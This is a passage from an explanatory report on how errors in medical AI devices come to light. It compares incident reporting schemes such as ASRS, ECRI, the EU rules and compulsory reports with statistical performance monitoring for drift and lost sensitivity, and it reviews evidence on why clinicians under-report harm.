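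Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of it.

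NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA who filed a report, and the FAA is not allowed to ask. NASA wrote its *Supporting Statement* in 2025 to renew its permission to collect the reports. The *Supporting Statement* attributes the steady supply of reports to NASA's independence from the FAA and to the protections, and predicts a significant loss of safety data without them.

NASA's aviation reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports for 2025, 85% of them forwarded by airlines that collect reports from their own staff. Processing costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report.

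ASRS cannot measure how often something goes wrong. According to the FAA, most reports go uninvestigated, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. The agency advises against using the reports to determine trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards and precursors of accidents. A similar system for algorithms could succeed by identifying hazards, even if it never produced an error rate.

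### Where the comparison with medicine holds

The comparison works best for caught errors. A pilot who notices that two charts disagree and a radiologist who notices that the software missed a tumour both know what happened, and nobody has been hurt. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* says that aviation incidents are much more common than accidents, and that the crew survives to explain them. It adds that after an accident, even a surviving crew member may not dare to admit a mistake.

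Fear of blame is a problem in hospitals too. ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, ranked failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth in its top ten patient safety concerns for 2026. In a press release quoted by the trade magazine 24x7, ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, says people can overlook early warning signs when clinicians don't feel safe reporting concerns.

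Aviation's promise of leniency is harder to copy. A pilot who breaks a rule has reason to fear a penalty from the FAA, which can promise not to impose one. A radiologist who accepted an algorithm's false all-clear is more likely to fear an employer, a licensing board or a lawsuit, and the FDA cannot offer protection from any of those. A radiologist who caught the algorithm's error and overrode it has done nothing wrong, so leniency is no incentive to report. A short form and a useful reply probably matter more in that case. Protection would matter most to clinicians who later discover that they accepted a wrong output, and their reports would be among the most informative about automation bias.

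A channel like ASRS mainly improves the last two of the four steps from an error to a report, because people are more willing to file and don't have to judge whether an event meets a legal definition. It helps much less with noticing the error. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude may hear about it from a controller within seconds, but no one alerts a radiologist who has just agreed with an algorithm's wrong all-clear.

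### Voluntary channels for AI errors

ECRI has run a free, confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it added a pathway for suspected AI errors and asked clinicians to report them even if the errors had not reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinical experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a hazard, they inform manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

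This makes judging easier, because a clinician can report a caught error without deciding whether it meets the FDA's definition of a malfunction. The network also accepts reports about AI tools used in patient care, including some that the device rules don't cover. Keeping reports confidential and replying to them may encourage people to file. A clinician needs only to suspect that the AI contributed, and ECRI's investigators can help determine whether it did.

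ECRI's own survey suggests that noticing errors, the first step in reporting them, is a serious problem. Of 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often the tools make errors. Many of the respondents probably don't use the tools themselves, so their uncertainty may partly reflect how little their colleagues tell them, a problem that a better reporting channel would help with.

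Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A doctor who remembers the consultation can recognise a wrong drug name in the draft, so scribes could produce many reports of caught errors. A radiologist has no similar memory to check an algorithm's all-clear against.

Hospitals can also report through patient safety organisations, which the federal government certifies to collect and analyse safety reports. One, run by ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, has gathered more than 8 million reports. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, recommend this route for AI in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). They want hospitals to record harm and near misses involving AI in their existing incident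 systems, then send details without names to a patient safety organisation where appropriate. They argue that voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn from one another without a "stifling regulatory burden".

Most ASRS reports travel in much the same way, from an employee to an airline and then to NASA. The main gain for hospitals would be easier filing, because staff could use a familiar form. But Joint Commission and CHAI also want the reports "blinded", so that nobody outside can identify the hospital. This could hide that ten reports of missed findings came from one place. A carefully designed report could still include the scanner model, the software version and a broad description of the patients. The FDA might also never see a report sent only to a patient safety organisation, so under the guidance hospitals should use the FDA's channels as well if the AI is a regulated device.

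Better forms would help whichever channel people use. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends a standard classification of AI incidents with room for each sector's needs. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals consider updating the kinds of incident they track, and give unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major drop in performance after an update as examples of events to capture. For a medical algorithm, a useful form would also ask for:

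- the software version
- the output that the user saw
- what the user did in response
- how the error came to light

Asking reporters whether AI was involved helps with attribution, because the question may prompt a doctor who finds a late-stage tumour to check whether an algorithm read the earlier scan. A code for "performance fell after an update" helps reporters recognise that such a problem is reportable. But extra questions could lead people to file fewer reports, and reporters already leave many fields blank. Software could fill in some fields automatically, such as its version and the time of the analysis.

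### Making reports compulsory

CSET considers voluntary reporting inadequate by itself. It concludes that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. For AI in every sector, it proposes a hybrid system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents, other people could volunteer reports, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as safety boards do in transport.

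Each part of the hybrid addresses a different weakness. The legal duty improves filing. Reports from the public could help identify errors, since a patient who learns of a cancer a year after a clear scan may be the first to suspect a mistake. Investigators would help determine the cause. With access to the software's logs, for example, they could check claims that outsiders now have to accept from the manufacturer, such as HeartFlow's conclusion that an analyst, not its software, caused a false negative.

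Combining these parts in one system could backfire. Wei and Heim point out that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often require opposite designs, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for doing so. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. For medical AI, manufacturers could still be required to report to the FDA, while clinicians reported to an independent body that kept their names confidential.

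Babic and colleagues propose a compulsory report that doesn't depend on an incident. Every three months, a manufacturer would have to tell the FDA if it had significantly updated an algorithm's training data or if the conditions of use had changed substantially. They give the example of a triage tool tested in general healthcare and then used to manage the queue for intensive care. The relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes may differ there, so the tool's predictions may be less accurate. Today nobody would report that change, because it isn't an adverse event.

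They would also use the quarterly update to encourage manufacturers to look for instability, meaning very different outputs for medically similar patients. In their example, a skin cancer algorithm responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it wrongly labels harmless moles as malignant more often in paler patients. Comparing similar patients could reveal this pattern, which a single patient's result would not show.

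A manufacturer knows when it has retrained its own product, so nobody has to notice, attribute or judge an error before the change can be reported. Such a report shows the FDA where to look, but it isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong. The instability checks do look for errors, so they are active surveillance by the manufacturer, which then submits the results through a reporting system. Both depend on the manufacturer's diligence, and the word "substantially" leaves it some discretion. Babic and colleagues expect companies to err on the side of reporting too much, but that seems optimistic when a company has a disappointing result.

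### Duties in the European Union

European device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, originally gave them 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. It also introduced trend reporting, which requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

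The duty to report trends improves how manufacturers judge an algorithm's errors. A single missed tumour may be among the misses the manufacturer expected, but a clear rise in misses is reportable even if no individual case is. However, the manufacturer can detect the rise only if it knows about enough of the misses.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim is an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. The requirement is meant to improve the filing of reports across many sectors, including some that have no reporting system.

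Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III covers fields such as employment and education, and Annex I includes the laws on medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Parliament wanted to move the other products out of the main Annex I regime too, but the final text moved only machinery. The duty is therefore unlikely to have much practical effect for most AI-enabled medical devices before August 2028.

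Even then it will add little for the tumour detector. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and device law still governs injuries. An algorithm that misses more tumours in one ethnic group might qualify as discriminatory, so Article 73 could require reports of a kind of failure that fits the device rules badly. But someone would first have to compare results across groups, because no single scan would show the disparity. The Commission will also be able to limit how the AI Act applies where a sector's own law has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

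### If nobody is aware of the error

Tougher penalties or shorter deadlines would not produce reports of errors that nobody has recognised, because the legal duty to report begins only when someone becomes aware of the event. Such measures could discourage a company from examining its product's performance, because it might have to report what it found.

Supporters of reporting can reply that a better system could get much more out of the errors people do notice. The table uses the first section's invented figures for 1,000 missed findings, with every step improved except noticing.

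| | Original figures | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Someone attributes it to the product | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Someone judges it reportable | 0.3 | 1 |
| Someone files | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Expected reports** | **0.3** | **20** |

Greater willingness to file would produce only 1.5 reports by itself, but the three repairs together would produce 20. Twenty good descriptions might be enough to show that an algorithm tends to miss tumours close to the heart, for example. Another 950 misses would go unnoticed, but the manufacturer might not need to hear about each one to correct the fault they share.

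Lawmakers could also borrow the wording of aviation's ten-day rule and start a manufacturer's reporting deadline when it should have been aware of a problem. A company could then no longer avoid the deadline by ignoring many similar complaints. But it would be much harder to prove that a company should have known about misses that had prompted no complaints, unless the law also said what the company had to check.

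The quarterly updates also avoid the problem, because they are due on fixed dates. But a hospital's patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. Babic and colleagues accept this limit, writing that "the best we can do is to encourage reporting of known changes", and also call for monitoring to identify changes quickly.

CSET recommends exploring automated data collection, which could alert manufacturers to some errors without anyone filling in a form. Radiology software could compare each algorithm's output with the radiologist's final report and record every disagreement. Some disagreements would come from the radiologist's mistakes, so someone would still have to establish what was wrong with the patient. Even so, manufacturers would learn of many errors that radiologists caught but were too busy to report. The software would not flag a false all-clear that the radiologist accepted,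 however, because the two would agree.

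## The case for measuring performance instead

To find a false all-clear that a radiologist has accepted, someone has to independently establish the patient's actual condition (the ground truth) and check the software's output against it. People who favour measurement want manufacturers, hospitals or regulators to do this routinely, including for outputs that nobody has complained about.

In practice, measurement doesn't depend on a busy clinician noticing a problem. Babic and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that some failures are properties of a device's performance over many patients, so even a careful report of a single case couldn't describe them.

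### When an 80% prediction is wrong

Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from this one case whether the device malfunctioned. Even if its probabilities are accurate, about 20 of every 100 patients given an 80% chance of disease will be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 such patients are ill, instead of about 80, the device is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs.

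A doctor could report any of the 70 healthy patients, and the manufacturer could fairly reply that it expects one in five such patients to be healthy. To show that the proportion is higher than that, someone has to count the healthy and ill patients together.

A single clinic could find an error this large quickly. If the device were well calibrated, the chance that three or fewer of ten patients given an 80% prediction were ill would be less than one in 1,000. But the clinic would have to keep a list of every patient who received the prediction, including those who were ill, and that would already be measuring performance on a small scale. If the true rate of illness were 75% instead of 80%, the clinic would need a list of more than 500 patients to have a good chance of noticing.

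Calibration is only part of performance. If 30 of 100 patients were ill, a device that gave every patient a 30% chance of illness would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the ill from the healthy.

### Drift, subgroups and similar patients

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the patients or their data change, but the relationship between the data and the disease stays the same. In concept drift, that relationship changes even though the data look the same as before.

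Babic and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men at high risk of diabetes and then used by older men who are not obese. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that replaces its MRI machines with ones with stronger magnets. A report about a wrong reading would describe one older man or one scan. It could not show that the mix of patients or images had moved away from the training data, because that requires comparing two populations.

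Concept drift could affect a triage tool that has learned that patients with a certain blood test result usually deteriorate. Suppose doctors then adopt a treatment that prevents most of the deterioration. The tool keeps giving the same warnings, but more of them are now false. Because it always gave some false warnings, the additional ones don't look unusual individually.

Babic and colleagues' own example of concept drift is less clear. In it, a tool moves from New York, where they say the most common chronic conditions are high cholesterol and hypertension, to California, where they are obesity and heart disease. Under Dolin and colleagues' definition, this is concept drift only if the same patient record implies a different risk in California. The distinction matters because a monitor can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but it also needs the patients' true diagnoses to test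 for concept drift.

A shift in the data does not always hurt a model's performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a shift in the input images that caused no meaningful loss, and recommends also monitoring the model's confidence in its outputs. Falling confidence can be a useful warning when diagnoses are slow to arrive, but it would not reveal a model that was confidently wrong.

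Dolin and colleagues therefore test for a fall in performance separately. They ask whether

performance before − performance now > τ

where τ is the largest fall that the people responsible are willing to tolerate. Alternatively, they test whether current performance is below a fixed minimum. That version could show that an algorithm no longer meets the specification on its label.

An average can hide a decline in one group of patients. If detection fell from 90% to 70% in a tenth of patients but rose to about 92% in the rest, the overall rate would stay at 90%. A report about one patient in the affected group would describe a miss, but showing the disparity requires comparing detection rates across many patients. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. An analyst who tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Dolin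 and colleagues point to methods that control this risk, but they consider finding the affected groups an unsolved problem.

Instability between similar patients takes fewer data to detect. Babic and colleagues express the ideal of stability with what mathematicians call the Lipschitz property. For any two patients x and x′, the difference in outputs should be no more than a fixed multiple K of the difference between the patients:

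|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × d(x, x′)

Here f is the algorithm, and d measures how much two patients differ in medically relevant ways. Choosing d takes medical judgement. A report about one patient normally contains only one output.

A partial exception occurs when the software analyzes the same patient twice. One of the 266 MAUDE reports described earlier gave two widely different sets of blood flow estimates for a patient who had just had a heart attack, but it didn't establish that the inputs were similar enough for the difference to count as instability.

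### A detector that gets worse

A missed tumour, unlike miscalibration, is an error in a particular patient, but a rise in the rate of missed tumours is not an error in any one patient. Suppose 1% of patients have a tumour, and a detector's sensitivity, the share of tumours it finds, falls from 90% to 80%. The last two rows of the table use the invented probabilities from earlier sections, before and after the repairs to reporting.

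| In 10,000 scans | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tumour | 100 | 100 |
| Tumours found | 90 | 80 |
| **Tumours missed** | **10** | **20** |
| Expected reports, original figures | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Expected reports, after repairs | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The number of misses doubles, but the most likely number of reports is zero in every case. Even if doctors discovered all 20 misses, each would look like the ten that the manufacturer expected. Unless the additional misses have something visible in common, such as a new scanner, nobody can tell which ten would have happened anyway.

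To detect the fall, someone has to count. The standard calculation starts with two choices: how often to tolerate a false alarm when nothing has changed (here 5%, in a two-sided test) and how often to catch a real fall of this size (here 80% of the time, which statisticians call the power). In the normal approximation, these choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of patients with confirmed tumours is then

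n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)²

= (0.588 + 0.336)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 86

Among 86 patients with tumours, the detector should miss about nine if it works as well as before and about 17 if it has got worse. Only one patient in 100 has a tumour, so finding 86 takes about 8,600 scans with known ground truth.

Real studies arrive at similar numbers. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, which tested software for breast biopsies, called for at least 94 cases of invasive cancer to check a performance goal of 80% at the same power and significance level. Rarer diseases require larger studies. The planning formula in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* divides by prevalence, so halving the prevalence doubles the sample. *Machine learning for determining lateral flow device results*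 evaluated an algorithm that reads Covid tests when about 0.2% of people were infected. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 50,000 samples to obtain 100 positives.

The figure of 8,600 scans assumes that the original 90% is known exactly. If the 90% also has to be estimated from a sample, each period needs about 199 confirmed tumours, or 19,900 scans. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 85%, would take about 316 tumours and 31,600 scans, even with a known starting point.

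A hospital that does 10,000 scans a year would need more than ten months to collect 8,600 scans, and then more time for the missed tumours to come to light. By then the detector would have missed about 17 tumours, nine more than it should have. Twenty such hospitals together could collect the scans in just over two weeks, but pooling helps only if the problem affects all of them. If sensitivity falls to 80% at one hospital and stays at 90% at the other 19, the average falls by just half a percentage point, which would take about 2.9 million scans to detect. The hospitals would therefore have to analyse their results separately as well as pool them.

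### What it would take to pool reports

A regulator could in principle collect a report on each of 20 missed tumours and add them up. Manufacturers already do something like this when they look for trends in complaints. Babic and colleagues show that one report can't reveal a fall in sensitivity, but a thousand reports might, depending on what else the regulator knows.

It needs the denominator that MAUDE lacks. To calculate sensitivity, it also needs the number of tumours that the detector found, and nobody files an adverse event report about a success. (Statistical screening, which a later section examines, tries to work around the missing denominator.)

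The regulator would also need ground truth for patients whom the algorithm cleared, and the choice of ground truth can greatly change the measured miss rate. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared the software's scores with cancers found at screening and with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. At a threshold that labelled 70% of the examinations negative, the software would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). An auditor who counted only cancers found at screening would put the share missed at about 2%, but across both groups it was 9.4%. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier image, so even better software might not catch them all.

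Sometimes the ground truth never appears. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that if a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then stays well, nobody knows whether the warning was right. Leaving some patients untreated to find out would often be unethical. For imaging software, the same review describes a cheaper substitute, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the algorithm's outputs. This method would also miss a false negative that the radiologist had accepted.

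Finally, the cases have to be a fair sample. If doctors report 40% of misses one year and 80% the next, perhaps after a news story, reports double even though the detector hasn't changed. Reports also over-represent patients who became seriously ill. Performance measurements can also use biased samples. A commentary on a skin cancer algorithm, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, questions a reported sensitivity of 95–100% because the algorithm had assessed only 10,925 of 14,500 cases. The original publication gave no breakdown of the rest. If they included many of the ambiguous cases, the reported sensitivity could be too high.

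Checking a random sample avoids much of this problem. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has cleared as normal without a radiologist. The radiologists could still miss tumours, and the sample would have to be large. In the worked example, 500 cleared scans would contain an average of about one missed tumour after the fall in sensitivity, up from 0.5 before it.

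A regulator that had the number of uses, the patients' true conditions and a fair sample could calculate the algorithm's error rate directly. It would not need to wait for error reports, although it might still want them to help explain errors.

### Who would do the measuring

This follow-up costs money, and few manufacturers have committed to it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

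The FDA has asked for ideas but has not yet required anything new. In its request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the agency acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI mentions periodic retesting, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and monitoring for drift. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The quality of that monitoring would then matter even more, because less would be known about the products patients were using.

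The 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reports that commenters disagreed. The American Hospital Association supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, partly because rural hospitals may lack the staff. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements and said existing quality rules were adequate. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models, which don't change by themselves after sale, may carry less risk and not need monitoring. Locking a model removes one source of change, but the patients, scanners and treatments around it can still change, and a locked model can't adapt to them.

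The hospitals' position also has a practical difficulty. A manufacturer can measure its product across many sites, but the later diagnoses that supply the ground truth are in hospitals' records, so hospitals would have to share those data even if manufacturers did the analysis.

### Failures that one case can reveal

Babic and colleagues suggest that many, perhaps most, problems with AI devices will not amount to an injury to an individual. They don't give a count, and MAUDE couldn't provide one. But plenty of algorithm failures can be recognised from a single case, including some in their own data, such as an emergency alert that never reached the right person.

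Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, give five invented examples involving medication. In one, an AI system relies on a mistaken record from outside the clinic and recommends daily methotrexate to a patient who should take it weekly. In another, it suggests an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin, a blood thinner. A pharmacist can recognise either recommendation as dangerous without a denominator or a year of follow-up, because each breaks a known safety rule.

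Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review such cases in meetings that don't assign blame, as surgeons do with deaths and complications. Two of the researchers classified the five examples independently and agreed on all of them. This suggests that experts can classify failures consistently once someone has described them, but not that busy clinicians would notice them.

Mui and colleagues point out that monitoring overall performance rarely explains a particular failure. It can also miss rare failures altogether. A flaw that affects one patient in 10,000 lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, far too little for an audit of 8,600 scans to detect. If the flaw produced an obviously dangerous recommendation, one good report could expose it.

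## Are reports missing because people do not file them? Evidence from drugs and hospitals

Making reports easier to file can recover many of the missing ones only if clinicians already recognise the problems. Researchers have studied missing reports for decades in drugs, hospital care and older medical devices. They have found that staff sometimes fail to recognise a problem and sometimes recognise it but don't file a report. In many other cases, staff saw that a patient was unwell but didn't think of it as something to report.

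### How many drug reactions go unreported

To find out how many reports are missing, researchers search intensively for adverse drug reactions in a group of patients, then check how many of those reactions reached the official reporting system. If they find 200 reactions and the system has reports of 12, the under-reporting rate is 94%.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, also found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. In the middle half of the studies, the rate ran from 82% to 98%, which means that between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported. Because that range is ninefold, a regulator can't reliably estimate the number of reactions to a drug by multiplying the reports by 17.

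Clinicians did not reliably report serious reactions at a higher rate. In five of the ten studies from general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions, so doctors reported serious ones about four times as often. In five of the eight hospital studies, however, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Another 19 studies each examined a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, and their median was 85%. Clinicians may recognise a reaction more easily when they already associate it with the drug, which might explain part of the improvement from 95%.

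These rates show how many reports are missing but not at which of the four steps, from noticing to filing, they were lost.

### The reasons clinicians give

In 1976 Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report drug reactions, later known as the "seven deadly sins". A 2009 systematic review of 45 studies found that knowledge and attitudes of this kind mattered more than a clinician's age, sex or profession. The same group added 65 newer studies in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) and concluded that little had changed. The table gives their figures for the main reasons, and its last column lists the step each reason is most likely to affect.

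| Reason | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it | Step most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: not knowing how to recognise a reaction, which ones to report, or how | 86% | 38% | Any of the four |
| Lethargy: no time, no interest, forgetting | 85% | 33% | Filing |
| Complacency: believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% | Attributing |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% | Filing |
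| Insecurity: believing it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% | Attributing |
| No form available | 34% | 37% | Filing |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% | Filing |
| Indifference: believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% | Filing |

Filing appears most often in the last column, which seems to favour better forms and incentives. But the most common reason in the review, ignorance, covers very different problems. A doctor who doesn't know where to send a report needs a web address, while one who mistakes a drug reaction for a symptom of the disease needs to know more about the drug.

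Surveys also tend to overstate the importance of filing. Doctors can remember being too busy to report a rash, but they can't list the reactions they blamed on the patient's illness. The people who answer may also be atypical, because someone who never thinks about drug reactions has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about reporting them. Response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the clinicians who didn't respond.

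### Trials of ways to raise reporting

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure what clinicians do. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies with about 62,000 participants for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They compared each way of improving reporting with usual practice.

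| Measure | Reports compared with usual practice (95% confidence interval) | Studies | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education session, reminder card and report form | 3.00 times as many (1.53 to 5.90) | 5 | Low |
| Hospital discharge form with added questions about drug reactions | 2.06 times (1.11 to 3.83) | 1 | Low |
| Letters or emails to GPs and nurses | 1.28 times (0.42 to 3.91) | 2 | Very low |
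| Mixed programmes with incentives, fines, education and reminders | 4.29 times (0.32 to 56.76) | 2 | Very low |

The evidence is strongest for the education sessions. In Shalviri and colleagues' illustration, they would raise reporting from 80 to 240 reports per 1,000 practitioners a year, or from one report per practitioner every 12 or 13 years to about one every four years. Certainty is low partly because the size of the effect varied widely between trials, and because in some trials the groups already reported at different rates before the education began.

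Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals*, calculated a similar increase of 3.5 times, but this isn't independent confirmation because they drew largely on the same trials from Portugal and Spain. Results in the individual trials varied by method and setting. Workshops for physicians raised reporting about fourfold, but telephone interviews with the same message made no significant difference. In another trial, a pharmacist's one-hour visit increased reports from community pharmacists but not from hospital pharmacists. Several effects faded within months.

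Financial incentives may also increase reporting. According to Paudyal and colleagues, reports rose by 855% after a Chinese programme of rewards and penalties, and by 379% after a Saudi incentive scheme. Neither was a randomised trial, so other changes at the same hospitals could have contributed.

These results give some support to the case for repairing reporting, but they don't show that filing was the main obstacle, because an education session can affect every step. As well as giving clinicians the form, it may teach them what a reaction looks like and persuade them that a suspicion is enough to report. Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold and reports about new drugs 8.7-fold, both more than reports overall. This hints that clinicians had learned to recognise or value different cases, although the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence from the discharge form is ambiguous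 for a similar reason, because its question about drug reactions also reminds doctors to consider them.

A better test of whether reports are missing because people don't file them would make the form easier to reach and change nothing else. One study in the Cochrane review did roughly this by adding a link to the form in hospitals' electronic patient records, but Shalviri and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to say whether the link increased reporting.

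Some of the increase could have been false reports, which none of the 15 studies counted. False reports probably don't explain all of it, because reports in which the drug was very likely to be the cause rose about 2.5 times. Even a genuine tripling would leave most reactions unreported. If clinicians report 6% of reactions, tripling that would bring the share to 18%.

### What reviewers found in hospital records

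Hospital studies can separate filing from the earlier steps more directly, because investigators can identify a harmful event first and then ask why nobody reported it. The most useful of these studies is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in January 2012 by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

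Nurses searched the medical records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, using a version of the Global Trigger Tool, a method that looks for clues to possible harm in a patient's notes. Physicians then read the suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Investigators asked the hospitals about each event and received answers on 293. Hospital staff had reported 40 of those.

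Hospital administrators said whether they would have expected a report for each of the other 253 events. They thought staff had probably not perceived 62% of all events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, reporting all of that 25% would have raised the reporting rate from 14% to 38%, which would still have left more than three in five harmful events unreported.

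However, the 62% doesn't consist only of events that nobody noticed. The administrators' explanations included these, each as a share of all 293 events:

- Nobody could perceive an error (12%).
- The harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%).
- There was little harm, or staff had put it right (11%).
- The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list (9%).
- Events of that kind happened often (8%).
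- Symptoms appeared only after the patient had left (5%).

In the second to fifth groups, which add up to 40% of events, staff may well have seen the harm and decided it didn't need a report. Training or a clearer list could change that decision, which is why the Inspector General recommended that federal agencies create a list of potentially reportable events. A list would help much less with symptoms that appear after the patient has gone home, because the hospital may never hear about them.

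These explanations come from administrators, who answered about two years later and often had to guess what staff had thought. Hospitals may also have failed to find some old reports. The totals are more reliable than the reasons. Still, even if the 62% figure is somewhat too high, forgetting to file is unlikely to account for most of the missing reports.

Reporting varied widely by type of event. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a definite moment, whereas an infection develops over days and can look like part of the patient's illness. Even among the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability, staff reported only two. The unreported events included four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients had received blood-thinning drugs.

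Some US states require hospitals to report certain events, but most still went unreported. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) found 35 such events in the same sample, of which hospitals had reported three. For 31 of the other 32, hospitals had no record that staff had recognised the event. The Inspector General concluded that hospitals were failing to identify events rather than neglecting to report ones they knew about.

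A missing record doesn't prove that nobody noticed a problem. Some of these patients had needed life-sustaining treatment, so staff knew they were in trouble but apparently hadn't classified it as harm from medical care. Other cases involved missed diagnoses, where staff may not have known about the problem itself.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2018, compared with 86% in the earlier study. Investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, so only 35% were confirmed as captured. The investigators also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*,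 hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the apparent progress may therefore come from active surveillance, with staff no more likely to file reports than before.

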